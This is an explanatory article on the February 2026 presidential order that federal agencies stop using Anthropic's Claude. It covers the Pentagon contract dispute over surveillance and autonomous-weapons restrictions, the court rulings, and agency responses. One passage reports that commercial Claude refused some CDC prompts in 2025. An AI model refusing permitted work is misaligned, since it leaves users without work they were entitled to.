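# President Trump's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology

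## Claude in the federal government and the dispute over its terms of use

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. The order arose from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic accepted nearly all such uses but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision.

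Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also had Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction, which stops an action while a lawsuit proceeds. On August 27, she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can issue this kind of final ruling without a trial when the parties do not dispute the key facts. An appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

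Much of the public record on the months before the order comes from Judge Lin's two opinions for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin relied heavily on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The government did not answer most of them, which settles the facts for the lawsuit, but the account still comes mainly from Anthropic.

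### How agencies came to use Claude

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose board may weigh safety and social effects alongside profit. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic described its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company launched Claude in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and generates text or code on request. With access to other software, it can also carry out longer tasks with little supervision.

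Federal agencies can buy software like Claude directly from its maker, through a contractor that builds it into a larger product, or under terms that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has negotiated for all agencies. Anthropic eventually sold Claude in all three ways.

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company whose software the military already used widely. Nextgov reported in *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026) that Anthropic first entered those agencies through its partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users. The models can work with documents marked Top Secret, and Anthropic built them to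 be better at handling languages and cybersecurity data that matter to intelligence agencies, and less likely to refuse military requests.

The approvals and direct deals followed quickly:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| After an 18-month vetting | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets the company support classified projects |
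| June 2025 | GSA and the Pentagon approve Claude under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, at the highest levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified data |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signs a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | GSA and Anthropic announce a deal to offer Claude Gov to the executive, legislative and judicial branches |

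Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, the same limit as similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's work began with finding suitable uses and was eventually to produce a prototype. Although the four contracts had the same limit, Anthropic, citing press reports, said Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model (one of the most capable then on the market) and the only one on its classified systems.

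The government seems to have been content with Anthropic before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026, three days after the order. An agency that no longer wants a product can end the contract for its own convenience. Barring a company from all federal contracting normally requires debarment, a regulated procedure that gives the company notice and a chance to reply.

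### The two usage restrictions

Anthropic sells Claude under a usage policy, which lists things customers agree not to do with it. The civilian version prohibits uses such as designing weapons and watching people without their consent. Anthropic loosened these terms for the government. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout, and the Pentagon used Claude Gov under those bans from March 2025.

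Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. It had neither trained nor tested Claude for that use. Language models sometimes present false information with confidence and can answer the same question differently on two tries. These faults are much less tolerable in a weapon than in a draft memo. The company did not object to such weapons on principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" once the technology is good enough. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

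The surveillance restriction rested partly on reliability too, since Anthropic feared that Claude might gather far more information about Americans than its user intended and so break privacy law by accident. But its main argument concerned surveillance that the law allows. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and do so for millions of people at once. In Amodei's view, this is legal only because lawmakers have not caught up with the technology.

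Anthropic's terms conflicted directly with the Pentagon's. The department demanded "all lawful uses," a contract term under which a supplier sets no limits beyond the law. Anthropic wanted its surveillance limit because it thought the law was too weak. A defense official could fairly object that a vendor was writing a rule that Congress had not written. Anthropic answered that a company may decline to sell its product for a given purpose, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

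Neither restriction gave Anthropic any practical control. The District Court described the policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

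A model's training can lead it to refuse a request even if the contract allows it. This happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was not using Claude Gov, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody produced evidence that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix.

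### From the GenAI.mil talks to the ultimatum

Anthropic and the administration were at odds politically well before their contract dispute. Dario Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and called Trump a "feudal warlord." In 2025 Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and criticized Trump's approach to chip exports. Its usage policy also caused friction with federal law enforcement agencies over surveillance. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it stoked fear of AI to obtain rules that suited it. Amodei published a rebuttal, and in December he met administration officials and senators to improve relations. The administration had nevertheless made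 both the $200 million agreement and the GSA deal with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, when the fight over state regulation was already under way.

The contract dispute began that fall over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. When Anthropic negotiated to add Claude to the platform, the department asked the company to drop its usage policy and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. Later in 2025, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, which put at risk work the department had been doing for months under the old terms.

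Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on January 9, 2026. He wrote in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), that the military must use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI behavior that does not quite match what people want.

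In a speech that month, Hegseth promised that the Pentagon's "AI will not be woke" and announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, would join GenAI.mil. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI said in early February it would bring ChatGPT to the platform. Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that by February 24, Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying the new network. This weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, but Claude was still hard to replace because it was on the classified systems.

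Meanwhile, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, were trading emails and draft contract language. On January 15, Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail and told Michael they came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" of the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. The emails continued until March 4, five days after the order, when Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

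One exchange between Anthropic and the Pentagon caused lasting trouble. Michael later testified in writing that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael took this to mean that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Lin saw it as an offer to be flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Both readings have some merit. A supplier that can grant or refuse an exception during an operation has a kind of veto, but Anthropic's would have covered only two uses that the existing contract terms already ruled out.

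Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and on February 12 he discussed the subject in an interview with the *New York Times*. Michael told the press that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things." In mid-February an unnamed Pentagon source told reporters that the department was close to cutting ties with Anthropic and would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

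Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. PBS News carried an account from an unnamed person who called the tone cordial and said that Amodei did not budge on either restriction. In an account the government did not dispute, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." But he said that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. Heck said he did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had compromised it.

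The meeting ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by Friday, February 27. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A senior Pentagon official, however, spoke as if the department would use both measures at once. The same official told reporters the deadline was 5:01 p.m., while Lin's opinions put it at 5:00.

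On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He called the two threats "inherently contradictory," since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The threats made sense as bargaining, because either would have hurt the company, but the claims they implied about Anthropic are very hard to reconcile. A government that truly feared sabotage would have little reason to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying its software.

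The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied the same day that the department wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nextgov quoted him as writing that this was a false story "peddled by leftists in the media" and that the department asked only to use Claude for all lawful purposes. If Parnell was right, the two restrictions would have limited the Pentagon little in practice, and Amodei wrote that to Anthropic's knowledge they had not slowed the military's use of Claude so far. The two sides still disagreed over who would set the limits. Amodei conceded that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors, and promised that if it dropped Claude, Anthropic would help move the work to another supplier and keep its models available for as long as that took.

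## What the order said and when it was posted

### The afternoon of February 27

Trump posted the order on Truth Social, his social media platform, at 3:47 p.m. Eastern on Friday, February 27, 74 minutes before Anthropic's deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth posted his own directive on X at 5:14 p.m., 13 minutes after the deadline. Anthropic recorded both times in the footnotes of its complaint.

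The order followed a day of public argument. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) reports that senior appointees at the Pentagon and the State Department spent hours beforehand criticizing Anthropic on social media. Emil Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex." That morning Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that he shared Anthropic's red lines and did not think the Pentagon should be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act. Altman's comments were awkward for the Pentagon because OpenAI was an obvious candidate to replace Anthropic.

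For the next 87 minutes, Trump's post was the only information available about the order. NPR's reporters noted in WYSU's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* (2026) that Trump had mentioned neither of the punishments Hegseth threatened on February 24. To Gizmodo, the six-month phaseout sounded like an extension of the deadline until Hegseth's post made the break with Anthropic clear. Anthropic said that neither the White House nor the Pentagon had contacted it directly about the status of the negotiations. Trump did not offer to withdraw the order if the company gave in by 5:01.

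Hegseth's post cited what Trump had already written on Truth Social, so Trump's post came first. But some later accounts differ. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* puts Hegseth's post first, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse treats the two as simultaneous. The sequence matters because Trump banned Anthropic from the whole government before the Pentagon had formally found that its products were a security risk. Hegseth signed that finding on March 3.

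### What Trump wrote

The post is a little over 200 words long, and only the third of its four short paragraphs contains instructions. In the first, Trump wrote that the country would never let "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights, and that such decisions belonged to him as commander in chief and to the leaders he appoints. At the end, he wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country," not an "out-of-control" AI company.

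In the second paragraph, Trump wrote that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had made a disastrous mistake by "trying to STRONG-ARM the Department of War" and make it "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution." He said their selfishness was putting troops and national security in danger. He did not mention surveillance or autonomous weapons, so readers could not tell from the post alone which terms of service were in dispute. He also did not accuse Anthropic of spying, sabotage or selling insecure software.

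The meaning of "strong-arm" became important in court. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read it as a complaint about public pressure. Judge Lin reasoned that both Trump and Hegseth surrounded the word with attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and that the private talks had been too respectful to be called strong-arming. The other reading, that the word referred to pressure in the contract negotiations, also has some support. Trump's sentence goes on to mention the terms of service, which are contract terms, and a supplier puts a kind of pressure on a customer who depends on its product when it holds out for its own terms. Either reading is possible from the sentence alone, and Lin also relied on the surrounding record.

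Trump then directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." The order went far beyond the military. In her March opinion, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could no longer use Claude to design its website. Trump did not define "technology." The word clearly covers Claude itself, and presumably a contractor's product with Claude inside it. It is much less clear whether an agency could keep running software that Claude had helped write.

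Trump added, "We don't need it, we don't want it," and said the government "will not do business with them again!" The second statement concerns future purchases, so it is a separate measure from the command to stop using Claude. Trump phrased it as a statement of intent rather than an instruction, but Lin took it as a ban on Anthropic ever holding another government contract. That seems right, because an official who signed a new contract with Anthropic the following week would plainly have been defying the president. Trump set no end date and named nothing Anthropic could do to get the ban lifted.

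### Who had six months

Trump told agencies to stop "immediately," but in the next sentence of the order he allowed a six-month phaseout for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using Anthropic's products "at various levels." He did not say which other agencies this included.

Reporters disagreed on the first day about which agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Brien and Toropin reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon, where Claude was already part of military platforms, had six months. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, also described the six-month period as the Pentagon's. Jones, Shalal and colleagues (2026), in *Trump says he is directing federal agencies to cease use of Anthropic*, reported for Reuters that the period also applied to other agencies that use the company's products.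 The military news site Defense One specifically included civilian agencies.

Neither reading fits the text well. If every agency that used Claude had six months, the command to stop immediately would only have blocked new uses. If only the Pentagon had six months, the plural "Agencies" is hard to explain. The most sensible interpretation may be that the extra time was for agencies that had built Claude deeply into their work, as the military had, and not for an office that used it to draft memos. But Trump did not say how to decide which agencies qualified, or who would decide. A cautious agency head had good reason to choose the strictest reading, since dropping Claude too soon was unlikely to cause trouble with the White House.

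Trump also did not mention contractors or subcontractors, so a company that used Claude in its own offices while working for a civilian agency had no instructions. He did not mention Congress or the courts either, and "Federal Agency" would not ordinarily include them. Both could still lose access because GSA's Claude deal covered them too. Defense One reported that GSA ended that deal the same day.

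### The threat of civil and criminal consequences

Trump ended the third paragraph by warning Anthropic to "be helpful during this phase out period." Otherwise, he wrote, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to force the company to comply, and it would face "major civil and criminal consequences."

Trump's threat applied to Anthropic's conduct during the phaseout. The ban itself had already penalized the company for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Ma's paraphrase, that Trump would act if Anthropic "doesn't obey," could be read as a threat to prosecute the company for that refusal. O'Brien and Toropin reported the condition correctly, as did Defense One.

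On this reading Trump was demanding what Anthropic had already offered, since Amodei had promised a day earlier to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier without disrupting military operations. The threat would then matter only if the company broke that promise. A broader reading is possible because Trump did not define "helpful" or say what Anthropic would have to comply with. Neither he nor Hegseth said whether the two usage restrictions still applied during the six months. If being helpful meant supplying Claude without those restrictions, Trump was repeating, in vaguer terms, Hegseth's earlier threat to compel the company. The words "during this phase out period" favor the narrower reading, but Anthropic's lawyers could not have ruled out the broader one.

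Trump named no law that would let him carry out the threat, and legal commentators do not seem to have tied it to one. The Defense Production Act is the natural candidate, since Hegseth had raised it three days before, but it would have been a shaky basis. An analysis in Lawfare described the act's broader powers as largely untested. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the law during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. But according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, presidents have barely used its power to allocate goods since the Korean War. Trump had also just written that the government did not need Claude, which would have weakened any argument in court that national defense required it.

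By March 2, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using that law in favor of the supply chain designation and the government-wide ban (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

The government might not have needed a special statute to carry out the threat of civil consequences, because it can sue a contractor that breaks a signed agreement, and Anthropic had signed several. For criminal consequences, prosecutors need a law that makes the conduct a crime and must prove the charge in court. Just Security stressed that the Constitution does not let a president punish opponents without a trial.

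Lin's account of the facts, which runs to August 2026, includes no civil or criminal case brought to carry out the threat. Michael also kept negotiating with Anthropic in the first days after the order, so the Pentagon was evidently not treating the company as uncooperative at that point. The threat may still have influenced those talks, though it did not stop Anthropic from suing on March 9.

### The Hegseth directive

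Hegseth's post was longer and angrier than Trump's. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind "effective altruism," a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about the dangers of AI. He repeated the charge of strong-arming and wrote that the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles." Unlike Trump, he said what the Pentagon wanted, which was unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

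He then directed the Department of War to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Anthropic was to keep serving the department for up to six months, until the department had switched to what he called "a better and more patriotic service." He ended by calling the decision final.

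The ban on contractors was the most drastic part of either post. Anthropic complained that Hegseth had not explained who counted as a "partner," what commercial activity he meant, or whether doing business with "the United States military" included business with the rest of the department. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote that, read literally, the ban barred defense contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the government, and from selling anything to Anthropic. Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors and also supply the cloud computing that Anthropic runs on, so Anthropic could not have operated if they had obeyed the ban to the letter.

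Hegseth's instructions also conflicted with each other. The Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through contractors such as Palantir. The second instruction required those contractors to cut off Anthropic at once, but the third required Anthropic to keep serving the department for months. Defense One noted that Hegseth did not explain why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks for half a year.

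At a hearing on March 24, the government stopped defending the contractor ban as written. Its lawyer told Lin that he knew of no statute behind the ban and agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all." He argued that only the formal designation had legal force, and that it covered Anthropic's products in national security systems. When Lin asked why Hegseth had publicly announced something with no legal effect, he answered, "I don't know." The government still declined to accept a court order against the ban, saying that the Pentagon was continuing to assess the situation. By then, the Secretary of War's statement that contractors could not deal with Anthropic at all had been public for 25 days.

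| | The order | The Hegseth directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and place | 3:47 p.m., Truth Social | 5:14 p.m., X |
| Who is bound | Every federal agency; Anthropic must help with the phaseout | The Department of War; the military's contractors, suppliers and partners; Anthropic must keep serving the department |
| What is forbidden | All use of Anthropic's technology, and any future business with the company | Any commercial activity between those companies and Anthropic |
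| For how long | Use ends immediately, or after six months for agencies "like the Department of War"; no end date for the ban on business | The contractor ban starts immediately and has no end date; the Pentagon keeps its service for at most six months |
| Stated authority | No statute; Trump invokes his role as commander in chief | No statute; Hegseth refers to Trump's order |
| Stated penalty | "Major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic is not helpful | None |

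### A post instead of a signed order

Trump issued the ban on Anthropic as a social media post with his name typed at the bottom. Presidents usually give agencies lasting instructions in a signed executive order or memorandum, which normally cites the president's legal authority, defines its terms, assigns officials to carry it out and sets any exceptions. Trump used a numbered executive order, published in the Federal Register, to give the Department of Defense its second name in September 2025, although that change had much smaller practical consequences than the ban.

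Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that the order had "no apparent statutory basis" and that agencies obeying it would be acting only on a post. They identified a law that could support a government-wide ban, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, but it requires 30 days' notice to the company and separate exclusion orders from the secretary of homeland security, the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon.

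Judge Lin treated the social media post as she might have treated a signed document. In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she called it a "Presidential Directive" and barred agencies from implementing it. She also found the choice of social media revealing, because announcing the punishment publicly before the Pentagon had begun the formal process made little sense to her except as a way to make an example of Anthropic. But a post is also a quick way to reach every agency at once, so the choice of medium is weaker evidence of motive than Trump's words.

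The format probably did hurt the government's case in another way, since White House lawyers drafting a formal order would probably have left out insults such as "Leftwing nut jobs." Earlier in 2026, a federal appeals court had sided with Trump in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a challenge to an executive order that unions called retaliatory. The hostile remarks in that case were in a separate sheet of talking points, not in the order, and the court decided that Trump would have issued the order even without the hostility. Lin distinguished that case because the insults here were in the directives themselves.

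The White House does seem to have considered a formal version. On March 9, the day Anthropic sued, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration was preparing an executive order to remove Anthropic's AI from the government and might issue it that week. CBS News' *Trump order cutting ties with Anthropic likely coming later this week* also cited sources who gave that timing. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation." Axios found little precedent for an order that cut ties with a named American company outside the normal purchasing rules. Even with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, Trump's first-term executive order did not name the company, and it took an act of Congress to do so.

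The week passed without an order, and Lin issued her injunction on March 26. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 29 the White House was drafting an executive action that could help agencies get around the supply chain designation and use Anthropic's newest models. Two days later, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described the order to remove the company as something the White House had "at one point considered." Trump seems never to have signed such an order. In her final ruling in August, Lin still quoted the Truth Social post as the president's directive.

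## How agencies and contractors responded in the first four weeks

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, apparently without instructions on how to do it. On Monday, March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was still waiting for detailed guidance. Officials had to decide for themselves what counted as Anthropic's technology and how quickly to stop using it. Most civilian agencies moved quickly, but the Pentagon, whose dispute with Anthropic had led to the order, was among the slowest.

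The best evidence of what agencies did is the administrative record, a file of emails, alerts and memos that the government gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to document its own decisions. The court summarized the record in August. Trade reporters filled some of the gaps by obtaining internal messages and questioning press offices.

### The first weekend

GSA's response affected the most agencies. On February 27, it told them that its USAi platform would "suspend availability of all Anthropic models immediately." According to GSA, agencies can use the platform to test and deploy AI models from leading companies for free. GSA also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, through which federal, state and local governments buy commercial products at prices GSA has negotiated. Sales through the schedule exceeded $52.5 billion in fiscal year 2025.

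At 6:21 p.m., about two and a half hours after Trump's post, GSA official Josh Gruenbaum announced that the agency had also ended its August 2025 deal with Anthropic, made under a program called OneGov. Agencies could still get Claude through companies such as Palantir and Amazon Web Services, but an office that wanted to keep using it would then have had to find another contract as well as defy the president.

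The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told its staff the same day that it had blocked Claude. State Department officials received an internal message instructing them "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub," with the reason given as "per POTUS" (the president). "Sub" means subcontractor, so the instruction covered other companies' products that contained Claude as well as anything the department bought directly from Anthropic.

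HHS also acted on Friday. FedScoop reported in *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* that the department's deputy chief AI officer emailed staff that it would be "disabling enterprise Claude" but would preserve their user history. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, rejected an internal request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited." It later announced the ban to the whole agency.

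### The week of March 2

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on X at 10:57 a.m. on Monday that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a similar announcement 15 minutes later. Lin listed Pulte's post among Friday's events, but Anthropic gave the post's exact time in its complaint, so the Monday date is probably right. Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the week.

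Pulte's agency regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, and has controlled them since the 2008 financial crisis. Both companies joined the announcement, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic sues US government over Claude ban and supply chain label* (2026). Neither is a federal agency in the ordinary sense, so their participation went further than Trump's words required.

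Also on Monday, the Securities and Exchange Commission instructed staff to "pull Claude off the website" and make sure nobody could see or use it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, told its teams to "pause work" on any projects it funded that used Anthropic's AI. It also sent Anthropic stop-work orders, which require a contractor to halt work while the government decides whether to resume or cancel it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also part of the Energy Department, told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down.

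Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the nuclear agency had its own research partnership with Anthropic, formed in August 2025 to build a tool for assessing nuclear-related knowledge. If the pause covered that project, Trump's order, which he had justified on national security grounds, was holding up research into nuclear risks.

On Tuesday the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude for Government "until further guidance is received." Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to cut off the whole department's access to Anthropic's tools. Such blocks can also stop employees from opening Claude's public website, which canceling a contract would not do. Several offices at the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in early March.

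NASA ended at least some access around the same time, but its spokeswoman said it was evaluating its AI systems and would "meet the six-month phase out requirement." NASA was unusual among civilian agencies in publicly relying on the six-month period. The others could have argued that Trump's phaseout covered them too, but most switched Claude off.

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and applied the ban to every contract with the defense industry. Meanwhile the military kept using Claude. In its complaint, Anthropic cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces had used its tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the order.

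On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By then, OPM's office workers had been without Claude for more than two weeks.

### Terminations, suspensions and agencies that did nothing

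The government later described the civilian agencies' actions as "internal IT housekeeping." Lin had to decide which of them amounted to final decisions, because one of Anthropic's legal claims depended on it. She sorted the civilian defendants as follows:

| Finding in August | Defendants |
| --- | --- |
| Final order to end use of Anthropic's products | GSA, OPM, State, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Treasury, Federal Housing Finance Agency, Energy, Homeland Security |
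| Steps to comply, but no proof of a final decision | HHS, SEC, Veterans Affairs, NASA, Commerce |
| No evidence of taking part | National Endowment for the Arts, Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board of Governors, Executive Office of the President |

Lin found that the Pentagon had also issued a final order, but it had relied on the Hegseth directive and the supply chain designation.

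Her categories are a poor guide to how much each agency's staff lost. HHS had given Claude to its entire workforce and withdrew it at once, but its action counted as interim because officials had not decided what to do next. OPM had barely started using Claude, yet its block counted as final. Commerce's International Trade Administration said it "no longer uses Claude," which sounds final, but the documents before the court did not establish a final decision by the department. Energy was nearly the reverse case, since the nuclear agency had spoken of a pause and a department spokesperson had described its Anthropic contracts as under review.

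Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the four defendants in the last row carried out the order or the other measures, but that does not establish that they kept using Claude.

### What civilian users lost

Nobody seems to have a full count of the civilian offices that used Claude. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found Claude or Anthropic mentioned in roughly half. The real share is almost certainly higher, because the lists exclude national security work and most research, and an agency that gets Claude through a cloud company may name only that company. Treasury's list did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products.

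Those engineers switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing xAI's Grok. A Treasury spokesman said the move had "proceeded easily," which is plausible because programmers can change coding assistants without rewriting their code. But most public accounts of these switches come from agency spokespeople, who had reason to say that a change the president ordered was painless.

Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in StateChat, an internal chatbot that thousands of its employees use to summarize, draft and translate documents. The new model's data ended in May 2024, according to an internal document, while a person familiar with the system said the Claude version had data up to June 2025. StateChat therefore lost about 13 months of information,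 a drawback for diplomats unless they supplied newer documents themselves. Employees who had built customized chatbots on Claude had until March 6 to move them to another approved model.

Even so, the State Department's StateChat stayed online. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order had shown that the department was right to build it on several companies' models. NASA may have been less well prepared. It was piloting a Claude chatbot that helped staff at Goddard Space Flight Center edit documents and understand code, and it planned another for Langley Research Center to handle sensitive but unclassified information. FedScoop could not tell whether either chatbot had a backup model.

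NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had announced in January that Claude helped it complete the first drive on Mars planned by AI, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

HHS probably took Claude away from the most people. It had made the chatbot available to all its staff only in December 2025. Employees could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, so they mainly lost the option of using Claude and any routines they had built around it in less than three months. Software that relied on Claude was harder to deal with. On March 2 the department told its divisions to identify which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to make changes yet. Those systems apparently kept running while the chatbot was off.

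Veterans Affairs may have had a similar gap. Its cybersecurity center used an Andesite AI product that ran on Claude to help staff investigate possible attacks. The department suspended "Claude for Government," a different product, and did not answer FedScoop's questions about its plans. OPM employees had been testing Claude for summarizing, drafting and help with decisions. A spokeswoman said the agency's work should not suffer.

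### Contractors and private customers

Contractors had even less guidance than the agencies, since neither post explained what contractors had to do. The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, advised its members to work closely with contracting officials. In a statement quoted in Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026), the council said a designation would require members to check how far they relied on Anthropic, search their supply chains and attest that they had complied. GSA's removal of Anthropic from its purchasing schedule added "another layer of compliance complexity."

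Law firms urged clients to act immediately. Taft warned in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* that defense contractors might have to certify that they did not use Claude, and it read GSA's actions as a sign that civilian agencies would follow the Pentagon. Other firms told contractors to audit their exposure and prepare alternatives. This was sensible advice for companies that depended on government work, but it meant some would spend money or drop Claude before anyone had established that they had to.

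Code that Claude had already written was a particular problem. Industry groups told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they did not know whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained such code. Small developers worried about open-source code that Claude might have helped write, which they often build on without knowing exactly where each part came from. The industry groups also asked whether a company could keep hosting Claude for customers with no connection to defense.

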